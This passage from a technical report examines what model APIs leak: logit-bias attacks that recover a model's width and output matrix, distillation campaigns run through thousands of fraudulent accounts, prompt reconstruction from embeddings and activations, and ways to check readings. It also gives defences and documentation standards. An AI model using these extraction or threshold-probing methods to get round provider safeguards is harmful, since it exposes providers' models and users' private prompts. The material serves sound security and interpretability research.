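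The argument also works for logprobs, because subtracting each row's average removes the constant by which they differ from the logits. For the large Llama 3 model, 8,192 rows would normally be enough to predict any further row, even though each row has about 128,000 entries. Real values contain rounding errors, so researchers look for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The rows also reveal $W$ itself, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The logits can't determine this mixing because, for any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W$ with $WG$ and $h$ with $G^{-1}h$ leaves every logit the same.

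Commercial APIs returned only the top few logprobs, but customers could recover the rest by setting a logit bias, an amount added to the logit of a chosen token. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the widths of two of its small models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2. Extracting the models' full output matrices cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full matrices of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it.

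Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness at about the same time and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, about 4,096. Their measurements pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because developers usually make widths powers of two and because faulty replies would push the measurement up. They also suggested that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters, like other models of that width. Both figures are reasonable guesses.

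After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning logprobs for the prompt's own tokens in 2023. Providers that later withdrew logprobs altogether gave no reason, so it's unclear whether this attack influenced their decision.

The output matrix is a small part of a model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 it has about 128,000 × 8,192 entries, or 1.5% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of an attacker recovering this one. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers didn't need to change their APIs, because knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, and customers could use the same structure to check whether a provider had changed the model they were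 paying for.

### Later work on extraction

Later theoretical work goes well beyond one layer. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the rank argument from single tokens to sequences. It proves that an algorithm with access to a model's logits can learn a close copy of its output distribution in polynomial time if this broader rank is approximately low. The algorithm has to choose its own queries, because even very simple models of this kind are widely believed to be impossible to learn efficiently from ordinary samples. But a polynomial-time algorithm can still require too much computation to be practical, and this one needs logits that major APIs don't return.

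Carlini and colleagues showed that logit bias is enough to recover the gaps between logits even when an API returns no probabilities. This took 3.7 calls per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five logprobs. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that the logits' absolute values can also leak from such an API, because computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones.

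Rounding can make two models with identical probabilities respond differently to the same change in their logits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 9.50 and 9.46 in one model, and 9.90 and 9.86 in another. The gap is the same, so the probabilities are identical. Now add 0.30 to each logit on a calculator that keeps three digits. The first model's logits become 9.80 and 9.76, so the first token still has the higher logit. The second model's become 10.20 and 10.16, which the calculator rounds to 10.2 for both tokens. Because they are now tied, the second model may choose a different token.

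Chen and Gong used this effect to recover exact logits for all 128 test prompts on each of three widely used programs for running models. They also extracted the whole output matrix of a tiny model with 260,000 parameters. They ran these attacks on their own computers with fixed settings. A commercial service would be harder to attack because it processes many customers' requests together, which can change the logits slightly from call to call. The fix, which takes little computation, is to subtract the largest logit before adding any bias. This hides the absolute values, and it didn't change the chosen token in any of 9,216 tests with random biases.

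### Copying a model by distillation

A competitor can copy a model's abilities by distillation without recovering any of its parameters. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student.

Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.07 and "Melbourne" 0.03. A sampled reply contains only one of these names. In training, the student's logit for token $i$ moves in proportion to

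$$t_i - q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the student's own probability and $t_i$ is the target. With a sampled reply, $t_i$ is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for the rest. With logprobs, $t_i$ is the teacher's probability $p_i$. The two targets agree on average, but estimating the 0.07 to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 650 sampled replies (0.07 × 0.93 / 0.01²), and logprobs give it in one call. They also show the student which wrong answers are nearly right.

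Reasoning text helps a student model in a different way, by showing it the method. A student trained only on the final answer to a problem, such as 491, has to find the method itself. Three hundred tokens of working give it 300 predictions to learn from, most of them much easier than predicting the answer directly from the problem.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues compared these sources of information in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this gain to a student model that started as a copy of Qwen3-0.6B from before the maths training. They also ran a similar experiment with programming tasks.

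| What the student learned from | Share of maths gain recovered | Share of coding gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k probabilities on the prompts | 12% | 46% |
| Full probabilities on the prompts | 56% | 44% |
| Answers written by the teacher | 96% | 100% |

The maths answers included worked solutions, and 2,000 of them were enough. The probabilities covered only the prompts, whereas customers who receive logprobs normally get them for the answer too. The table therefore doesn't show that probabilities are less informative than text at the same positions. Training on both the teacher's answers and its logits recovered 103% of the maths gain, but that run also used extra text, and each result is an average of only three runs, so the probabilities may have added little. Copying is easier when the student and teacher start from the same model, as they did here. Even so, withholding logprobs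 gives a provider that sells worked answers little protection against distillation.

The labs' complaints are mostly about text. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters, 2026).

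Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, but DeepSeek's prompts included requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. Google described a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

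These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also used its report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But if the accounts are broadly right, the campaigns didn't need internal signals, since Claude's API returned no logprobs. The accounts also suggest that distillers value reasoning text enough to seek it out when a provider hides it. Summaries can leak some of the hidden reasoning, and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* reports that some developers, whom it doesn't name, deliberately make their summaries less clear.

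### Reconstructing what a user wrote

Prompts may contain medical details, contracts or a company's hidden instructions, and some signals preserve nearly all of this text. The first clear demonstrations used text embeddings, each of which is a list of numbers representing a whole passage. Many companies buy embeddings through an API to search their documents. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding, then correct the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the original. The model recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. The researchers concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as the original text.

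That method needed a separately trained model for each type of embedding. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed this requirement and could still recover the key information in a text.

Token probabilities leak prompts as well, since the probability of each next token depends on everything before it. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed prompts from these probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved the results by combining the probabilities from several steps of a reply, using the rank argument to compress each full distribution without losing information. Using 32 steps instead of 16 raised prompt recovery by another 5 to 27 percentage points. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model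 and passes the logprobs on to its users could therefore reveal its instructions to the chatbot.

Activations are the most revealing signal. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models almost never map two different prompts to the same activations. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no matches. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations in time proportional to the prompt's length. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to output probabilities.

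The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so the billions of tests are important evidence that the result holds in practice. Even when only one input matches the activations, it can be hard to find, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Someone who obtained activations from a closed model and couldn't run the model to check guesses would have a harder task than these researchers did.

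A rough calculation shows which signals are large enough to hold a prompt. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a 100-token prompt fits into about 212 bytes. The activation for one token at one layer of the large Llama 3 takes up 16,384 bytes. A list of 20 logprobs takes up 160 bytes, so the lists for two positions could in principle hold the prompt, though much of that space holds information about other things. One 4-byte probe score can hold fewer than two tokens.

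Even a small signal can be sensitive. A high score from a probe for medical information reveals something about the user even if nobody can recover any of the prompt. Feature labels and written descriptions are more sensitive because anyone can read them without reconstructing anything.

Deleting the text from a log doesn't make it anonymous if the signals remain. A hospital that deletes its patients' conversations after 30 days but keeps the activations for debugging may in effect have kept the conversations. If it sends those activations to an outside monitoring company, it should assume it has shared the text too. When someone asks it to delete a patient's data, the hospital needs to delete the signals as well. Replies need similar care because *PTP* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing prompts from the reply text alone.

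### What each defence protects and costs

| Defence | What it helps protect | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Fine detail about the output layer and the prompt | Probabilities of unlikely tokens, small signs of model changes |
| Top-k limits | Most of the probability distribution's long tail | Labels that fall outside the list |
| Noise | The model's width and output matrix | Accurate thresholds and comparisons |
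| Verdicts in place of scores | The safety check, and almost all of the prompt | The choice of threshold, ranking by risk |
| Filtered feature lists | Against steering towards harmful content | Features for detecting that content |
| Vetted customers | Against anonymous copying | Access for small or unknown customers |

Rounding probabilities to two decimal places would have little effect on simple classification. In Dong's restaurant example, "Neutral" would change from 0.979 to 0.98 and still pass a 90% threshold. "Negative" would fall from 0.004 to zero, which has no logprob, so a customer could no longer compare unlikely labels. But rounding does little to protect logits if the caller can also use logit bias. Carlini and colleagues recovered logits even from replies that contained only the chosen token, which is about as heavily rounded as an output can be.

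Top-k limits hide information. In Nie and colleagues' maths model, the tokens outside the top 20 together held 17.6% of the probability on average, and an outsider can't tell from a single top-20 list how that probability is divided among them. Customers lose little, since most only want the leading alternatives.

Noise is more damaging. If the provider added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logprob, the customer who wanted to detect a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 would need about 1,500 calls before the update and another 1,500 after it, instead of a handful. An attacker could average the noise away the same way. If the provider instead added the same noise every time it received the same prompt, repeating a call would reveal nothing new. Customers could still compare results over time, but their thresholds would be less accurate.

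Restricting combinations of features may affect customers less than degrading the values. Carlini and colleagues estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when a caller can use logit bias and logprobs together, so a provider could allow either one but not both in the same call. It could also replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would block their attack and keep one of the setting's main uses. They also propose adding random dimensions to the final layer, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. That would hide the true width with almost no effect on customers, but it wouldn't stop distillation.

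Safety checks need different treatment, because callers who can see a safety score can use it to work around the check. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals much less, and the provider could still let each customer choose the threshold. The provider would have to limit how often customers could change it, since a few calls with different thresholds would reveal the score.

Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour from Ember, its former feature API, before launch. It also filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Removing them made sense for a product that let customers steer a model, but a company that wanted to detect threats or explicit material would have needed them. A provider could reduce this problem by blocking such features only for steering and still returning their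 readings to customers it trusts.

Deleting a feature from the list also doesn't remove the direction it represents. In the earlier two-number example, if a provider deleted "Golden Gate Bridge", whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), a customer could still get the same effect by adding 0.6 units of "bridges" and 0.8 units of "San Francisco". Large dictionaries contain many overlapping directions, so providers still need to filter the model's input and output.

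Vetting customers lets a provider offer detailed signals without degrading them, but it only works if the provider knows who the customer is. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that the fraud most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. It has since tightened verification for all three. Stricter checks will also exclude some legitimate researchers and small companies those programmes were meant for. They don't protect the people whose prompts are in the data, since a vetted customer's logs can still leak.

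## Format, stability and verification

A customer who passes a provider's vetting and receives detailed readings still has to decide whether to build anything on them. Suppose a company that sells monitoring software writes a rule to alert staff whenever feature 20417, labelled "threats of legal action", has a strength above 4. The rule is useful only as long as 20417 keeps its meaning and the model stays on sale. The same email also has to give nearly the same reading each time, and the software has to be able to match the reading to the right words. The company also has to trust that the number came from the model it is paying for.

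### Whether a feature number has a fixed meaning

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to match each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

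By that measure, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% overlap, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which are less sensitive to the seed than newer designs that keep a fixed number of features per token.

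A feature can look sound and still be missing from the next dictionary. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a description that scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The closest match in the other dictionary activated on short groups of letters inside longer words. A legal publisher that relied on the first feature would lose it if the provider retrained the SAE with a new seed.

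The 0.7 threshold is also loose for anyone who sets alerts. Suppose a feature in one dictionary has the direction (1, 0), its match in a second dictionary has (0.7, 0.71), and each feature's reading is the dot product of its direction and the activation. The activation (10, 0) gives readings of 10 and 7, while (0, 10) gives 0 and 7.1. An alert set to trigger above 4 would therefore go off for the second activation with the second dictionary but not with the first.

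A provider could at least find out which features are likely to recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each feature. On average, about 75% did. This is higher than in the earlier study, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the paper compared only decoder directions. Most features appeared in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The unstable ones were active on fewer tokens (0.18% compared with 0.44%) and contributed little to reconstructing the activation, and many responded to word fragments. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that each SAE divided that region differently.

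Training ninety-six dictionaries would be excessive for a large model, but even ten extra ones would be informative. If a feature appeared in all ten, its true rate of recurrence would be above 74% with 95% confidence, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones.

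### How larger dictionaries change the features

Providers may want to replace a dictionary with a larger one to get more detailed labels, but this can split existing features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, periods and commas. Each new feature is easy to understand, but a customer who wanted punctuation in general now has to find all of them.

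Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still works on most inputs but misses some it should cover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a "starting with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short". The cause is the same sparsity penalty that favoured one "Golden Gate Bridge" feature over "bridges" plus "San Francisco". A single "short" feature that already includes the initial S incurs a smaller penalty than "starting with S" plus a second feature for the rest of the word.

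*A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the highest average rates at about 0.35 but notes that the researchers measured them against directions learned by supervised probes, which may not be the model's own units. The tests also concerned the first letters of words, so the rate for legal threats could be quite different. Larger SAEs don't converge on a definitive list of features either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some features in larger SAEs combined several features from a smaller one.

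### Neurons as a fixed alternative

Neurons avoid the problem of seeds because they are part of the model itself. A neuron here is one of the hidden units of an MLP. In most recent models, an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU and $g_i$, $u_i$ and $w_i$ are weights of the model. Neuron $i$ adds a multiple $a_i$ of its fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream. Anyone with the weights gets the same neuron 2760 in layer 28, with no second network to train.

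Researchers had mostly given up on reading neurons individually because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model packs more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's core hypotheses. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that this explanation was wrong. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron, since $a_i$ can be positive or negative.)

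Much of the change comes from reinterpreting existing evidence. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects a V shape, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In language models, he describes neurons that grow offshoots during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

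Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. The figures depend heavily on that definition. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, but another judge might count the same neurons very differently. The newsletter thezvi praises the work but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata also warns against treating the score as precise.

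Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model that read a neuron's description could also predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. That comparison is fairly easy, but a customer needs to separate legal threats from ordinary complaints, which resemble them far more than random text does. The researchers also concede that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

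*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) responds directly to the 2.9% result by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The post also points out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert counted, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

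At 6 bytes each, 286,000 neurons per token would take about 1.7 MB, which is a lot of data for an API and more than all the layer activations in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A customer could still request a handful of neurons with almost no overhead, so the objection to data size is much weaker for that use. Nanda's other concern, reported by Hindustan Times, is that people may understand only part of what a neuron does. This limits what anyone can conclude when a neuron doesn't activate.

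Other teams have used different tests and also found support for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of which texts activate them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John, so a provider that labelled neurons that way would have missed what it does.

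The practical gain is a signal with a stable identity, but customers would lose some accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, in open models, chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. None of this work covers GPT-6 or Claude. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, but considers it reasonable to expect that some would.

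### Carrying an alert into the next model

A feature is specific to one model, however well it is understood. Suppose the monitoring company's client receives 10,000 emails a day, 100 of which threaten legal action. The rule on feature 20417 catches 80 of the threats and raises 40 false alerts. The provider then announces an update. The figures below are invented, but each row describes a change the provider could plausibly make.

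| Change | Threats caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned model, old dictionary; readings fall by 10% | 65 | 30 |
| Larger dictionary; a new feature absorbs threats over data breaches | 52 | 40 |
| Dictionary retrained with a new seed; 20417 now tracks percentage signs | 15 | 1,485 |
| New model of a different width; the old dictionary can't run | 0 | 0 |

Staff would notice 1,485 false alerts within an hour. The failures in the second and third rows are more dangerous because the rule still works, but less well, and nobody sees the emails it misses. In the second row, 15 threats had readings between 4 and 4.44, so a 10% fall took them below the threshold. The failure in the last row also goes unnoticed if the software treats an empty field as zero.

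Evidence on fine-tuning is fairly encouraging. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model could reconstruct the activations of its chat version well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for the first-generation Gemma 2B. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, which makes sense because it usually makes modest changes to existing weights and doesn't involve renumbering neurons. Even with good reconstruction, a particular threshold may not still work, as the 10% example shows.

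A newly pretrained model's neurons and directions start from random numbers, so neuron 2760 in the new model has no relation to neuron 2760 in the old one. Using one model to read the activations of a model from another family can fail completely, as when Ministral answered none of the currency questions from Llama's activations. Researchers have methods for finding corresponding features in different models, but a provider would have to apply those methods and publish the matches.

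Some changes to a model can break a reading while leaving the model's answers the same or nearly the same. The sum in the MLP formula doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a provider could shuffle the neurons and change every neuron's number without changing the output. Some methods for storing weights at lower precision first rotate the whole residual stream and correct for the rotation elsewhere in the model. The text stays almost the same, but a probe with the old weights would read the wrong directions.

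A set of labelled examples is therefore the customer's safest asset. If the monitoring company keeps 200 real threats and a few thousand ordinary emails, it can send them to both models, look for the features that now separate the two groups, and choose a new threshold. If the provider offers raw activations, the company could train a new probe instead. It needs permission to keep the emails and a period when both models are available.

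Snapshots provide some of that time. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider promises not to change until retirement, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet about 14 months after publishing features for it in May 2024. But a promise about weights doesn't cover the extra fields in a reply. Google's preview versions of Gemini 3 stopped returning logprobs overnight, and Goodfire closed its Ember API, so a customer would need a separate promise for each signal.

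### Why identical calls give different readings

Readings can still vary within one snapshot because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Inside a model, the order depends on how the server divides up the work, which often changes with the number of requests it is processing together. A customer's reading can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

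In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested how much a model's text varies when the same prompt is repeated. They asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times to tell them about Richard Feynman, at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. They got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", presumably because the two continuations were so close in probability that rounding could change which one ranked first.

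The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55 and an improved one took 42. A provider would probably not accept a 60% slowdown for all its traffic, but it could offer this mode to customers who need to reproduce a reading for an investigation.

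Rounding has a small direct effect on a probe. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can be off by up to about 0.4% per number. If a probe adds up 8,192 products with a typical size of 0.05, and their errors are independent, its logit varies by roughly

$$0.004 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{8192} \approx 0.02.$$

That moves a score of 0.90 by about 0.002. Errors build up from layer to layer, so the real variation could be several times larger, but it would still affect only cases close to the threshold. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can occasionally route a token to a different expert, which leaves neurons in the original expert with no reading.

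The bigger problem comes once the generated text differs between calls, because the readings are then for different words. To test repeatability, a customer should submit the same finished text each time and request readings on it, without generating a new reply. Different hardware and lower-precision weights need separate tests because they can shift all the readings in one direction, and averaging repeated calls wouldn't remove that error.

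### Tokens, layers and units

Another company's software also needs the exact location of each reading in the text. Token positions are a poor reference because models split text differently. "Canberra" may be one token in one model and two in another, so "token 57" can refer to different words. Character positions in the original text work better, provided both companies count accented letters and emoji the same way.

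Attaching a reading to the right token also takes some care on the server. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The server merged tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and split long prompts into chunks, so the engineers had to tag every activation with its source text, its position in that text and its chunk. If a commercial service got the position wrong by one token, a warning about an invented name could appear on the word before it. A mistake about the source text could send one customer's readings to another.

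"Layer 32" is ambiguous as well. The activation may be read before or after the MLP adds its output, written $h'_\ell$ and $h_\ell$ in the residual-stream equations. Some software also numbers layers from 0 and some from 1. The widely used Transformers library puts the token's embedding first in its list of activations, so entry 32 is the output of the layer that many other tools call 31. A probe trained on activations from one of these points and applied to those from another would probably give plausible but worse scores, and no error would be reported.

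Neuronpedia has the closest thing to a standard address for a feature. For example, one page is for the feature at index 8970 of the source "32-RESID-BATCHTOPK-65K" for Qwen3-32B. The source name gives the layer, the residual stream, the type of SAE and the dictionary size. The page also names the SAE's files, the language model that wrote the feature's label, "clamping", and the 16,384 text samples used to display the feature. Commercial providers could adopt this scheme with little work, though they would need to add the model's snapshot and numerical precision.

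The units of feature strength vary between SAEs. Some SAEs have feature directions of length 1, while others allow any length. A strength of 5 on a direction of length 2 contributes as much as a strength of 10 on a direction of length 1, so a threshold of 4 on the first is equivalent to a threshold of 8 on the second. Some SAEs also rescale the model's activation before encoding it. Probe scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the share of bad examples in the training data.

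Attribution graphs have a working file format but no independent standard. Circuit-tracer, an open-source library that grew out of Anthropic's research, saves a graph as a list of nodes and a list of weighted links, and Neuronpedia can display it. Each feature node refers to a feature in a particular replacement network. A recipient without that network's feature dictionary can display the graph but can't tell what its feature nodes represent.

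A wider standard would fit most obviously in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to log what their software does. Its 2025 conventions for generative AI include fields for the model requested, the model that generated the response, the temperature, token counts and the reason for stopping. They also include an entry for evaluation results, which could hold a probe score. They don't define fields for activations, features, layers or dictionaries, and no other widely used standard does either.

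Even the visible behaviour of AI agents has no agreed format yet. Beacon, an open-source tool from Asymptote Labs, extends OpenTelemetry to record agents' prompts, commands, tool use and file edits. In Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon*, Asymptote's chief executive says the industry lacks a normalized schema for agent activity, and that a standard for detection rules remains an open problem. The gap is real, although Asymptote markets itself as the solution. A provider could send internal readings today in custom OpenTelemetry fields, but every monitoring company would have to learn that provider's field names.

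### Checking that a reading is genuine

A customer can test some signals against the model's behaviour. If a logprob implies a 70% chance that the reply begins with "Canberra", about 70 of 100 sampled replies should begin with it. To test an attribution, the customer can delete the passage it identifies and see whether the reply changes. Customers can't check probe scores and feature readings this way. A provider could run a small classifier on the text of the reply and call the result a probe score. That score could be useful even though it wasn't computed from the model's activations. Testing it on labelled examples would show whether it works, but not whether it came from the activations.

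Customers have reason to check which model they are getting. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared replies from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with replies from the released weights. Eleven services produced measurably different distributions of text. Lower precision or different settings could cause this without any fraud, but a probe fitted to the original weights might still give wrong results.

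TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a more direct check. As the model writes, the server records the 128 largest values in its last activations and packs them into a 258-byte code for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a 1,000-token answer. A verifier with the same weights runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the values, allowing for rounding differences. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false positives.

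The same pass would let the verifier recompute the probe score or feature reading, and the verifier could check a random sample of calls instead of repeating them all. If the provider faked 1% of its readings, a random check of 300 would catch at least one fake with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The provider would have to commit to its readings before learning which calls the verifier had chosen.

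This arrangement suits open-weight models, since the customer or a hired checker can download the weights. For a closed model, an outside auditor would need access to the weights. TOPLOC can show that a text is consistent with a model's activations, but not that the server sampled the tokens fairly. For example, a provider could generate ten answers and send the one with the lowest risk score.

Cryptographic proofs could let a provider verify its results without showing anyone the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the result. A probe would add only a short calculation. The zkLLM system (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kB. That might be acceptable for a disputed loan decision but is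 far too slow for live traffic. Secure hardware, which signs a statement about which program it has loaded, is much faster, but customers have to trust the chip maker and the provider's description of the program.

All these methods link a reported number to the computation that produced it. None can prove that feature 20417 detects legal threats, so a customer still has to test that label on real emails.

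### The minimum a provider would have to document

For a third party to rely on a reading, the provider would have to state at least the following.

| Item | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot, numerical precision, earliest retirement date |
| Reading point | Layer and how layers are numbered, before or after the MLP, prompt or answer tokens |
| Probe or dictionary | Version, and whether feature numbers carry over to the next one |
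| Meaning | Source of the label; catch and false-alarm rates on a described test set, including harmless lookalikes |
| Scale | Units, rescaling, highest value seen, code for a missing reading |
| Position | Character range in the original text |
| Repeatability | Spread of readings on a fixed text, across batches and hardware |
| Changes | Notice period for the signal itself, and time to run old and new versions together |
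| Verification | Who can recompute a reading, and which commitments the server makes in advance |

The provider could publish most of this without revealing its weights. It should also supply a test file of perhaps 100 fixed texts, each with its expected readings and an allowed margin. The monitoring company could run the file every morning and suspend its rule on feature 20417 if the results fell outside the margin. Some of the texts would need to have readings close to 4, because a small change in the model would affect alerts there first.

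## Reasons to expose or withhold internals, and who has access now

A test file of expected readings helps only people who can take readings. At the end of 2026, whether someone can do so depends mainly on which model they use and whom they work for. Anyone with enough hardware can read every activation in an open-weight model. A few outside organisations have agreements with closed labs that let them examine certain models and records.

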